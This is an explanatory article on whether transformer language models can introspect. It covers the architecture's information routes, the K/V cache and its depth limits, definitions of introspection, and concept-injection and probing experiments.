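# Introspection in transformer language models: what the architecture permits and what trained models use

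## What it means for a language model to introspect

A large language model is a program that continues text, and nearly all current ones use a neural network design called the transformer. When a user asks a model about itself, it readily describes its reasoning, confidence, or intentions. Researchers who study introspection want to know whether such descriptions are ever right because of what happened inside the model, or whether they only repeat how people talk about their own minds.

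In a September 2025 post, "How information flows through transformers", the online writer Janus argued that later computation in a transformer can access the internal states behind earlier text along a vast number of paths, and that anyone who calls introspection impossible in principle misunderstands the architecture. Janus left open the separate question of how trained models use these paths.

In *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call it a common misconception that language models keep no state from one token to the next. Models do keep such state, but this does not show that any particular statement a model makes about itself draws on it. Even if every earlier state can influence the next word, a model could still write about its "feelings" using patterns learned from novels and interviews.

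### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a numbered position. At every position it predicts the next token. In *information flow in transformers*, an explanation for non-specialists, the blogger nostalgebraist uses the sentence "Fido is a dog". Almost any noun could follow "a". "Dog" becomes likely only because "Fido" appears two positions earlier, so the computation at "a" needs a way to get information from that position.

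At each position the model keeps one long vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Information in the stream persists unless a later block's output cancels it.

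Models vary a lot in size. The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 16 layers, 2,048 numbers in each residual-stream vector and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. GPT-3 has 96 layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, each residual-stream vector in the largest models can have tens of thousands of numbers.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. A head computes three things from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. Then it adds up the values according to those weights. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the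 value at $j$, the head retrieves

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

and writes a transformed version of $r_i$ into the stream at $i$. Keys settle where a head looks, and values settle what it gets from there. During generation, software normally stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a K/V cache to avoid recomputing them. For introspection, what matters is that a head computes keys and values from the residual stream, which above the first layer holds the results of earlier processing as well as the identity of the word. A later position that attends to "Fido" therefore receives something the model computed about "Fido".

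After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model has two possible sources of information about its own past: the text it has produced, which anyone else could also read, and the internal states that accompanied the text, which its attention heads can access.

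An assistant is trained in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, and post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For the openly documented Olmo models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, about 130 times fewer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes post-training as supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then tuning on preferences between responses, then reinforcement learning. Both phases can shape what a model writes about itself without giving it any access to its internal states. The pretraining text contains many descriptions of people's inner lives, and post-training can teach an assistant which claims about itself to make or avoid.

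### Reading and changing internal states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to detect a property of the text, such as whether it is in Spanish. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, points out that this does not show that the model uses the information.

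The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, $h_\ell$, computing $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$ as if the remaining layers added nothing. The same article gives an example from a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" and "legs" appear among the highly ranked words after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. In early layers the lens often produces gibberish because, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, it relies on every layer representing things in the same coordinates.

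Unlike those two methods, which only read the computation, a steering vector changes it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made steering vectors by comparing a model's activations on prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything" and extracting the direction that separates them. When they added the "cat" vector to the activations during generation, the model began discussing cats unprompted. In concept injection, the experimenter adds such a vector without changing the input text, then asks the model whether anything in its internal state has changed.

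Activation patching copies the activity of a component from one run of the model into another. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, run the same prompt with and without an injected vector and swap the outputs of selected attention heads between the two runs. If the swap changes the model's answer, those heads help produce that answer.

### Lindsey's four criteria

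A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, true or false. The most widely used test of whether a self-report is introspective comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic paper that first appeared online in 2025. The test requires the model to describe some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four conditions.

To count as introspection, a model's description of itself must be true. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, the last of which was revision, and said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. The account is a plausible description of how a person might write a poem.

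The description must be *grounded* in the state it describes, meaning that a different state would have caused a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it is repeating a phrase from its training without inspecting its own architecture.

Experimenters usually test grounding by changing a state and checking whether the report changes too. This test can mislead because, as Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn in *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, the intervention may produce a correct report along a path that never passes through the state. For example, if a model trained to take risks describes itself as risk-seeking, the training data may have taught it the behaviour and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett compare this with a person who has read that people rely on the availability heuristic (judging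 how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) and correctly guesses that they are using it now, without having noticed it at work.

The *internality* criterion requires the causal path from a model's state to its report to stay inside the model. If experimenters steer a model to obsess about a topic, it may recognise the obsession after writing a few sentences. The report would be accurate and would depend on the steered state, but would fail this criterion because the model inferred the obsession from its own text, as any other reader could have.

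*Metacognitive representation* requires the model to represent the fact that it is in the state, before or while it makes the report. In Lindsey's example of a failure, an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model may begin its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it add "love". The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not represent being in the state before it produced the word.

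A self-report is introspective if it is accurate (accuracy) and the state it describes caused it (grounding) through a path inside the model (internality). Metacognitive representation is a further requirement on what that path contains, and it is by far the hardest to check. Lindsey did not demonstrate such representations directly, but tested for them indirectly by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought, since pushing the model toward "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes". Researchers dispute whether this is enough, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, insist on evidence of second-order computation, which is computation about the model's own states.

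Accuracy is hard to test in practice because the experimenter must know the model's true state independently of its report. Concept injection is appealing largely because the experimenter puts the concept into the activations and so knows it is there. But as Lindsey acknowledges, injection creates a situation unlike anything a model encounters in training or deployment. Success there need not carry over to states that arise normally.

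### Lighter and stricter definitions

Comșa and Shanahan propose a less demanding, "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model's account of how it composed the elephant poem doesn't qualify, since it most likely imitates human accounts. In their positive example, they asked Gemini to estimate whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it reasoned that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and answered "relatively low". There was a causal link because the temperature affected the responses, which Gemini then used to reach its answer. But this link ran through the model's own output, which internality excludes.

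Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and the answer depends on their actual temperature, but nobody would call it introspection. The person has not used privileged access, a route to facts about oneself that an outside observer does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such access with the usual example of hunger, which people know they feel without having to observe their own behaviour. For Song and colleagues, a process counts as introspection if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any method a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation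 or less.

They then tested the temperature case on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. The models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, and judged whether their temperature was high or low. Almost regardless of the real setting, they answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second study, a model judging its own sentence did no better than a different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence, and neither was more accurate than guessing.

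That is good evidence against treating temperature reports as introspection, but it bears less on other internal states. Temperature is applied to the output scores after the network has finished with a position, so the setting never enters the residual stream. A model could in principle infer the temperature better than an outsider by comparing the sampled tokens with its own earlier predictions, traces of which may remain in the K/V cache. Song and colleagues found no sign of this, though a single short sentence gives a model few tokens to compare. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence on privileged access as mixed. It cites one experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained on records of that behaviour, and a second in which models' grammar judgements matched their own word probabilities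 no better than they matched those of other models.

Other definitions fall between these. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "introspection" only for self-reports that are accurate and grounded. If a report and the behaviour it describes share a proximal cause in the network, they treat that as evidence of grounding. Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition more compelling than the lightweight one.

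Some philosophers think that functional definitions of introspection are too permissive. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that genuine introspection requires a persisting subject to whom the introspected states belong, and that language models have no such subject. Zakharova also argues that a model bases its self-reports on public text, which would support a judgement about another system equally well, and that a definition based on self-monitoring includes many self-regulating systems that do not introspect. The objection about public text applies directly to the temperature example, but it has much less force against a report that depends on an injected vector, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Experiments on activations cannot resolve the argument about a subject, and the criteria above do not presuppose one. The criteria also do not address subjective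 experience, a question that Lindsey explicitly sets aside.

### From a state to an answer

An internal state can lead to a true statement about itself only if four conditions are met. There must be a path from the state to the computation that produces the answer. Information about the state must travel along that path. Some part of the model must respond to this information, for instance by detecting that it is unusual. That response must then affect the answer despite other influences that favor different words.

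Each link needs its own kind of evidence. The transformer's design shows which routes exist. Probes can find a trace, but Zou and colleagues note that information about an injected change may be present in a model's hidden states without appearing in its answers. To establish a reaction, researchers have to patch or remove components and see whether the report changes. The answer is easy to observe but also to misread, since a "no" could result from a break at any earlier link.

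Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into the middle layers of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the opening turns of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought, so only the cached keys and values could carry the information forward. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a change too small to notice in the model's replies. But the logit lens showed a preference for "yes" on injected trials that emerged around layer 48, peaked near layer 60 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When the researchers added a document to the prompt that summarised Janus's argument and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" under injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

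So a trace of the injected representation survived in the cache and affected later layers, and with the plain prompt most of its effect disappeared just before the output. It is less clear what the model was reacting to. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the representation may simply have persisted into the later computation, and do not claim that the model represented that it had been altered.

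## How earlier internal states can reach later computation

Within a conversation, a transformer processes each new token using keys and values that it computed from its earlier internal states. Many explanations of language models overlook this and hold that a model sees only the words already written and has to guess, as any other reader would, why it wrote them. On this view, asking a model why it chose a word two sentences ago invites it to make something up, because the computation behind that word is gone. A transformer on its own does carry nothing over from one conversation to the next.

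### One attention step in detail

Take an earlier position $j$, a later position $i$ and a single layer. The residual stream enters the layer as the vector $h_j$ at one position and $h_i$ at the other. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out what happens next in the common design where each block normalises the stream before using it:

$$\bar h = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}} \odot \gamma$$

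Here $d$ is the width of the stream and $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each of its numbers. Normalisation throws away the length of the vector and keeps its direction, so a state twice as long gives the same result. Each head then computes its query, key and value:

$$q_i = R_i W_Q \bar h_i, \qquad k_j = R_j W_K \bar h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V \bar h_j$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ stay fixed after training. $R_i$ and $R_j$ are rotations that depend only on the position number, and they let the match between a query and a key reflect how far apart the two positions are. The match becomes an attention weight:

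$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{s \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in a query. The sum covers position $i$ and everything before it, never anything after. With these weights the head forms its sum of values, $r_i$. An output matrix $W_O$ brings that sum back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds the results of all heads to what was already there:

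$$\hat h_i = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O\, r_i$$

The MLP then adds its own contribution, and the total goes into the next layer.

If the state at position $j$ differs from usual while the words stay the same, the difference can reach position $i$ in two ways. It changes the value $v_j$, and with it the content that the head retrieves. It also changes the key $k_j$, which can make later positions attend more or less to $j$ and so change the weight given to each value they retrieve.

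The effect through the keys is narrower than the effect through the values. A head's matching score depends on the two states through a single matrix, which combines $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ independent directions. In a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is 256, Qasim and colleagues found that 70 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the matrix's strength in the median head. Changing a state outside those directions has little effect on such a head's attention weights.

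### Counting the routes

A single attention step is the shortest connection between two positions. Information can also stop at a position in between, go through some processing there and move on from a higher layer. Janus counted the possibilities for information that has to travel $m$ positions to the right and $n$ layers up:

$$\binom{m+n}{n} = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

Janus's formula counts the routes by which information can move up $n$ layers and $m$ positions to the right. The information passes through $n+1$ attention blocks, including those in the starting and ending layers. In each block it can move any number of positions to the right or stay where it is, as long as the moves add up to $m$. With $m=2$ and $n=1$ there are three routes: it can move both positions in the lower block, both in the upper block, or one in each. With $m=n=10$ there are 184,756 routes. From the first of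 32 layers to the last, across a hundred positions, there are about $10^{30}$. The actual number is higher because the formula ignores the choice among heads and the choice, at every layer, between passing through the MLP and bypassing it.

These figures show that blocking any single connection does not cut a later position off from an earlier one. But they are a poor guide to how much information gets through, because all the routes end in the same vector of a few thousand numbers, most overlap for much of their length, and some carry far more information than others.

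Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, put this last point into a theorem. They asked how strongly the final state at the last position, $y_n$, responds to a small change in the input at position $i$, $x_i$. Simplified, their bound is

$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\| \le C \sum_{\text{routes } i \to n} \; \prod_{\text{layers}} \left( \frac{A_{ab}}{\beta} + \delta_{ab} \right)$$

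where $a$ and $b$ are the positions that a route connects at a given layer, $\beta$ stands in for the effect of normalisation, and $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 when the route stays at the same position and 0 otherwise. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, which they are not, but the form of the bound is instructive. Each route counts for the product of the attention weights along it, so a route with many jumps counts for very little unless every one of those jumps has a large weight.

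For example, suppose that $m=n=10$, every jump has an attention weight of 0.05, $\beta$ is 1 and staying in place counts as 1. Only 6,446 of the 184,756 routes (3.5 per cent) make three jumps or fewer, but they account for 93 per cent of the total weight. Half of all the routes make six jumps or more, and together they account for about 0.03 per cent of it.

At each position, an attention head's weights add up to one, however many earlier positions there are. A longer text adds routes from earlier states to later computation, but the head has to divide the same total weight among more positions.

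Barbero and colleagues connect their bound to failures in trained models. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a long row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. This fits the bound, since an early token has many more routes to the final state than a late one. They also compared Gemma 7B's final internal states on two rows of ones that differed by a single digit. By a length of about 50, the difference between the states was close to the smallest that the model's number format can express. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct.

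The collapse bears on Janus's more speculative suggestion that when information from many routes arrives in superposition, added together in one vector, the mixing is probably not very destructive, and that redundancy among the routes helps later computation reconstruct the original states. Long rows of identical digits are an extreme case, and Barbero and colleagues found that varied digits delayed the collapse. Still, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a general tendency of transformers to "over-mix" information as they get deeper and as the text gets longer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that during generation the model produces each new token from the state at the last position, so information missing from that state can affect one token after another. The number of routes does not determine how much of an earlier state survives the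 mixing, so researchers have to measure this in each model.

### How much one position can pass on

A model's specifications give an upper limit on how much a position can store for later use. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads in each layer, so each head works with $4{,}096/32 = 128$ numbers. To save memory, groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer has eight sets. Each layer therefore stores $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token, and the 32 layers together store 65,536 numbers per token.

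With a vocabulary of 128,000, one sampled token can convey at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. The stored keys and values take up about a million bits at the usual 16 bits per number, some 60,000 times as much. This compares storage space, and the amount of useful information in the cache must be well below the maximum. Still, it shows that very little of a model's state has to pass through sampled tokens to reach later computation.

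Janus also wrote that values move forward without much loss of dimensionality, so that a later position could in principle get nearly everything in the earlier residual stream at that layer. This overstates what Llama 3.1 8B can pass forward, because its value matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 1,024. Such a linear map sends at least 3,072 independent directions to zero, and no later position can recover the information along them at that layer. The Gemma 3 model that Qasim and colleagues studied maps 2,560 numbers to 1,024. Janus's remark fits models in which every head has its own keys and values, as in the OLMo 3 configurations that *ArchSpace* (2026) lists. Even in Llama, information lost at one layer may still reach later positions, because the residual stream carries it to the next layer, whose value matrix may preserve those directions.

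Concept injection gives a convenient case for following a single trace along one of these routes. Let the state at position $j$ have length 1, and let an experimenter add a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. (Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.) The sum has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.12$. Scale it back to length 1, as normalisation in effect does, and the added vector makes up $4/4.12 \approx 0.97$ of the result, while the original state has shrunk to 0.24. If position $i$ then gives position $j$ an attention weight of 0.05, and if the value and output matrices preserve the length of the vector, position $i$ receives

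$$0.05 \times 0.97 \approx 0.05$$

of a unit along the injected direction, where a unit is the length of a normalised state.

That addition is small, but a later layer could plausibly use it. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, an unrelated vector of length 1 typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 0.016$ along any given direction, and the trace is three times that. Contributions from several altered positions also add up, so six tokens with the same injected vector and a weight of 0.05 each would deliver about 0.29. However, the assumption that length is preserved is optimistic, because a projection from 4,096 dimensions to 1,024 keeps only about half the length of a vector that points in a random direction.

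Doubling the injection strength from 4 to 8 raises the added vector's part of the normalised state only from 0.97 to 0.99, while halving what remains of the original state. This depends on where the model normalises. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the OLMo 2 models normalise what each block writes to the stream instead of what it reads. OLMo 3 uses the same order. In these models, at strength 4, the value vector from the altered position keeps about four times its usual length, so an attention weight of 0.05 contributes about 0.2 before the block rescales its output. The same injection strength may therefore have different effects in different model families.

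### What later positions cannot read

Attention also limits which earlier states a layer can read, because each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream as it enters that layer. At a later position, layer 10 can therefore read what layers 1 to 9 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 20 computed there, even though that result is already in memory.

*information flow in transformers* describes the resulting trade-off between how processed the past information is and how many layers remain to work on it. Early layers at a new position can read only lightly processed information from earlier positions, while late layers can read highly processed information but have few layers left to use it. The post attributes the restriction to training. If layer 1 at one position needed the output of layer 30 at the previous position, the model would have to finish each position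 before starting the next. Without that dependency, it can process all positions of a training text at once, one layer at a time.

This limits how late in the layers a state can form and still be used in a self-report. If a 32-layer model forms a judgement in layer 24 while reading a sentence, and someone later asks about it, the positions of the question and answer cannot retrieve the judgement before layer 25. That leaves eight layers to find it, interpret it and turn it into a word. A preference that emerges only in the last few layers might leave too few layers for any report to use it.

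The final layer's output never becomes a key or a value, so it affects later positions only through the token sampled from its probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" 51 per cent and "no" 49 per cent, and the sampled token is "yes". Later positions receive that token and can attend to what the lower layers computed at the position before it. Those computations may well contain signs that the choice was close, but later positions cannot access the final probabilities.

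A model can get around the depth limit only by writing text. Each token it writes is fed into layer 1 at the next position, so a result from a late layer can go through the layers again if the model puts it into words. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, as the only path from later layers to earlier ones in a transformer. All other information moves to later layers or later positions.

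They measure the limit as the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ operations, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Lengthening the text from about 1,000 tokens to about 131,000 raises this bound by only 140 operations, or roughly one per cent. A longer conversation therefore gives the model much more material to draw on but barely extends the chain of operations it can perform before writing the next token.

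Later positions can't directly access some of what a layer computes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP expands the stream to 14,336 hidden units, then projects the result back to 4,096 numbers. Only this projection is added to the stream, so later positions can't look up which hidden units were active. Queries and attention weights aren't stored in the cache either. If a user asks which earlier words a model relied on, the model has no record of its attention weights to check and would have to infer the answer from what its attention heads added to the stream.

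In many recent models, distance also limits which earlier states a layer can read. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) notes that modern designs generally place several layers of local attention, which cover only a limited stretch of recent text, between layers that can attend to everything. This keeps the K/V cache small. In *Olmo 3*, three of every four layers reach back 4,096 tokens, and the last layer always has full attention. The 32-billion-parameter version has 64 layers, so only 16 can read directly from a state more than 4,096 tokens back. Local layers can still pass along information from further back in stages, if the positions in between picked it up. The Gemma 3 model mentioned above has a higher proportion of local layers, 29 out of 34.

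Other designs change the routes that information can take. *ArchSpace* reports that Qwen3.5 has one full-attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it token by token, so later positions can't look up a separate entry for each earlier one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that with recurrent layers in general, information still moves only up through the layers or right to later positions, but the longest silent chain of computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text.

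A more radical change would remove the depth limit. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses "full-bandwidth transformers", which pass hidden states forward from position to position alongside the written tokens and can do so through a whole context. In such a model, results from late layers could reach early layers without going through words. There is no sign that leading models work this way. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's present models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

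### Does the cache only save recomputation?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it proves nothing about introspection. Software could delete the K/V cache after every token, run the entire text through the model again and get the same next token. The sceptic concludes that the text and the weights determine every internal state, so the model has no private memory and only rereads the text at each step.

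The keys and values that a transformer caches can be recomputed from its residual stream. Qasim and colleagues did this for six small models and got exactly the stored numbers in full-attention layers. The models also generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache when they always took the most probable token. In practice, tiny rounding differences can arise when software performs the same sums in a different order.

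Recomputing a transformer's earlier states from the text still gives later positions access to them, because the recomputed states are the same as the originals. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its state depends only on the text up to that point. Running the text again after ten more sentences therefore reproduces the state the model was in when it first chose the word, including anything it had computed for use later in the sentence. vgel and colleagues make the same point, noting that inference providers can recompute keys and values and that this is identical from the model's point of view.

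The reply holds only as long as the preceding text stays the same. If a conversation exceeds the model's context limit, the software may drop the beginning and recompute the rest. The new states are then computed from less text and can differ from those that produced the earlier words.

In an ordinary run, the internal states add no information to the text and the weights taken together, because someone who has both can calculate every state that the model could consult, as well as the final-layer probabilities that it can't. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that, under conditions that hold for GPT-2, no two texts produce the same set of final hidden states, so the states also determine the text. The states do give later positions the results of earlier computation, such as an interpretation of an ambiguous word or a plan for the end of a line. A reader who has only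 the transcript doesn't have these results, but could recompute them with the weights.

Privileged access therefore has to mean an advantage over an observer who lacks the full weights or has no more computing power than the model, as in the definition by Song and colleagues. It can't mean access to facts that nobody else could find out.

Ordinary runs are therefore poor tests of introspection. When the text fully determines a model's internal state, a correct description of that state may come from the state or from the text, and repeating the run with the same text cannot show which. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a vector to the model's activations while leaving the text unchanged, so any systematic difference in the model's answers must come from the altered state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues fixed both sides of the first exchange in advance, so only the cache could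 carry the injected concept into later computation. Deleting the cache and recomputing it from the text would remove the concept.

Such an experiment can also check that information moves only along the routes the formulas allow. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 models nine numbered sentences and, at layer 6, added a vector to the words of one of them. They then compared the states at positions after that sentence with those from a run without the vector. When they blocked all attention from these later positions to the altered sentence above layer 6, the difference fell to exactly zero. When they added the vector at a layer above the one they were measuring, the measured states did not change. The change therefore reached later positions only through attention and did not affect lower layers. Both results held in a trained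 model and in networks with random weights. Even without training, the states at later positions carried some information about which sentence had changed.

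## Traces a probe can read before the model can report them

If a change to one sentence leaves a trace in later states even in an untrained model, reporting the change must require more than the trace. Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at eight points in pretraining, from the random starting weights to the released base model. At each point, they trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's internal state and asked the model to name it on the same trials.

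### Nine sentences and one added vector

The prompt warns the model that some sentences may be altered "from the inside", in its processing of them. Nine short numbered sentences follow, such as "The dog barks loudly." The prompt then asks "Which sentence was altered?" and ends with "Answer: SENTENCE", so that the next token should be a digit. The experimenters inject the same vector at each word of one sentence:

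$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, r_L\, \hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is a vector of length 1, $r_L$ is the median length of the model's own states at the injection layer $L$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 4$ the added vector is four times as long as a typical state, the same ratio as in the earlier worked example. Half the vectors represented concepts such as volcanoes or chess, and half pointed in random directions.

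The model's answer is whichever digit from 1 to 9 gets the highest score, so guessing is right 11.1 per cent of the time. The probe takes the residual stream $h_T$ at the same final position, in a layer above the injection, and picks the sentence

$$\hat k = \arg\max_{k}\,(w_k \cdot h_T + b_k)$$

In the 32-billion-parameter model each state has 5,120 numbers, so the nine weight vectors $w_k$ contain 46,080 weights. The experimenters fitted them to only 288 labelled trials at a time. A probe with so many weights can easily memorise its examples, so they scored it on passages not used in the fitting. As a control, they also trained a second probe on shuffled labels, and its score stayed close to chance.

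For the 32B model at strength 4, with the probe at layer 24, the results were:

| Stage of training | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

At the 8.4-billion-token checkpoint, 1,000 steps into the 656,000-step first stage of pretraining, the probe already makes very few mistakes, but the model's answers are no better than chance. The released base model gets most trials right, so the ability does not depend on post-training.

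The comparison favours the probe, which has hundreds of labelled examples and only one task. The model gets no examples and has to understand a question in English. After 1,000 steps the model may be unable to answer any question about a numbered list, in which case its 11.1 per cent is weak evidence about introspection in particular.

Accuracy falls from 89.6 per cent at layer 0 to 37.7 per cent at layer 6, with the same weights, question and strength, so a failed report should be interpreted cautiously. Someone who had tested only layer 6 might have concluded that the base model can barely locate such changes. Layer 0 is close to a best case, because Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after looking at a wider sweep, and the released model answered most accurately there. The state after the first block may also still be close to an encoding of the word, so the model might treat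 a large addition there much like a garbled word. Success at layer 0 therefore need not carry over to states that form deeper in the network.

At layer 6, the model answered correctly on 42.8 per cent of trials with concept vectors and 32.6 per cent with random directions. Random directions therefore worked in this test, although the models Zou and colleagues studied scored below chance on them.

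### When models learn to answer

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested a similar ability without using concepts. Their prompt contains two copies of a sentence, labelled A and B. While the model processes one copy, they perturb the output of every attention block and MLP. They either set a random share of the values to zero and scale up the rest (dropout, which some developers use in training) or add Gaussian noise. They then ask the model which sentence was perturbed.

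All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, located the disturbed sentence with about 80 per cent accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 per cent. A model might achieve this by picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To test for this, the experimenters disturbed one of two different sentences and asked about their content, for instance which one was about animals. At strengths where Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B located every disturbance, they still answered more than 95 per cent of these content questions correctly.

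Fornasiere and colleagues repeated the localisation test on ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B. At step 0 the model never answered "A" or "B". It did from the next checkpoint on, but its accuracy stayed around chance for most of pretraining and rose only in the last checkpoints. The model could answer the content question about undisturbed sentences well before it could locate a disturbance, so difficulty with two-way questions explains only part of the delay.

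Together with the early success of Rubin and colleagues' probe, this suggests a long period of training in which the model understands simple questions and carries a readable trace, but its answers do not yet reflect the trace. But the evidence comes from two different experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues did not train probes on their checkpoints. They also set the disturbance strengths using the finished model and warn that earlier checkpoints may be more fragile.

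The form of the question matters as well. The released base model of OLMo 3.1 32B locates the disturbed sentence almost perfectly when the experimenters compare only its scores for "A" and "B". When they show it a single sentence and ask whether a perturbation was applied, it answers at chance, with or without a disturbance. (Post-training later changes how readily it says yes.)

In a harder test, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a single sentence with either dropout or noise and asked the model which they had used. They point out that a simple probe should easily tell the two apart, and that the puzzle is how a model connects the difference with the right words. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples. When they called the disturbances "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise in up to 86.7 per cent of trials, and its choices tracked the disturbance more closely as the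 strength increased. None of 50 sets of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most models improved when the prompt included labelled examples, which gave them some of the help a probe gets from its training data. Three passed 75 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed around chance.

### Traces in untrained networks

In Rubin and colleagues' main sweep, the probe finds the altered sentence in 37.2 per cent of trials at step 0, when the weights are still random. The control probe with shuffled labels scores 11.3 per cent.

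They then removed the instructions and the question. They built three networks with the OLMo architecture and random weights, and injected a random direction into one of nine sentences at layer 6. The probe read layer 24 at a line break after the list, and they tested it on new directions and on sentences from a separate pool. At strength 8 it was right 31.5 per cent of the time immediately after the list and 21.5 per cent after another 256 tokens. Without an injection, the scores were 11.5 and 10.9 per cent. At strength 1 the probe was right only 12.2 per cent of the time immediately after the list, so in these networks the trace is readable only when the change is large.

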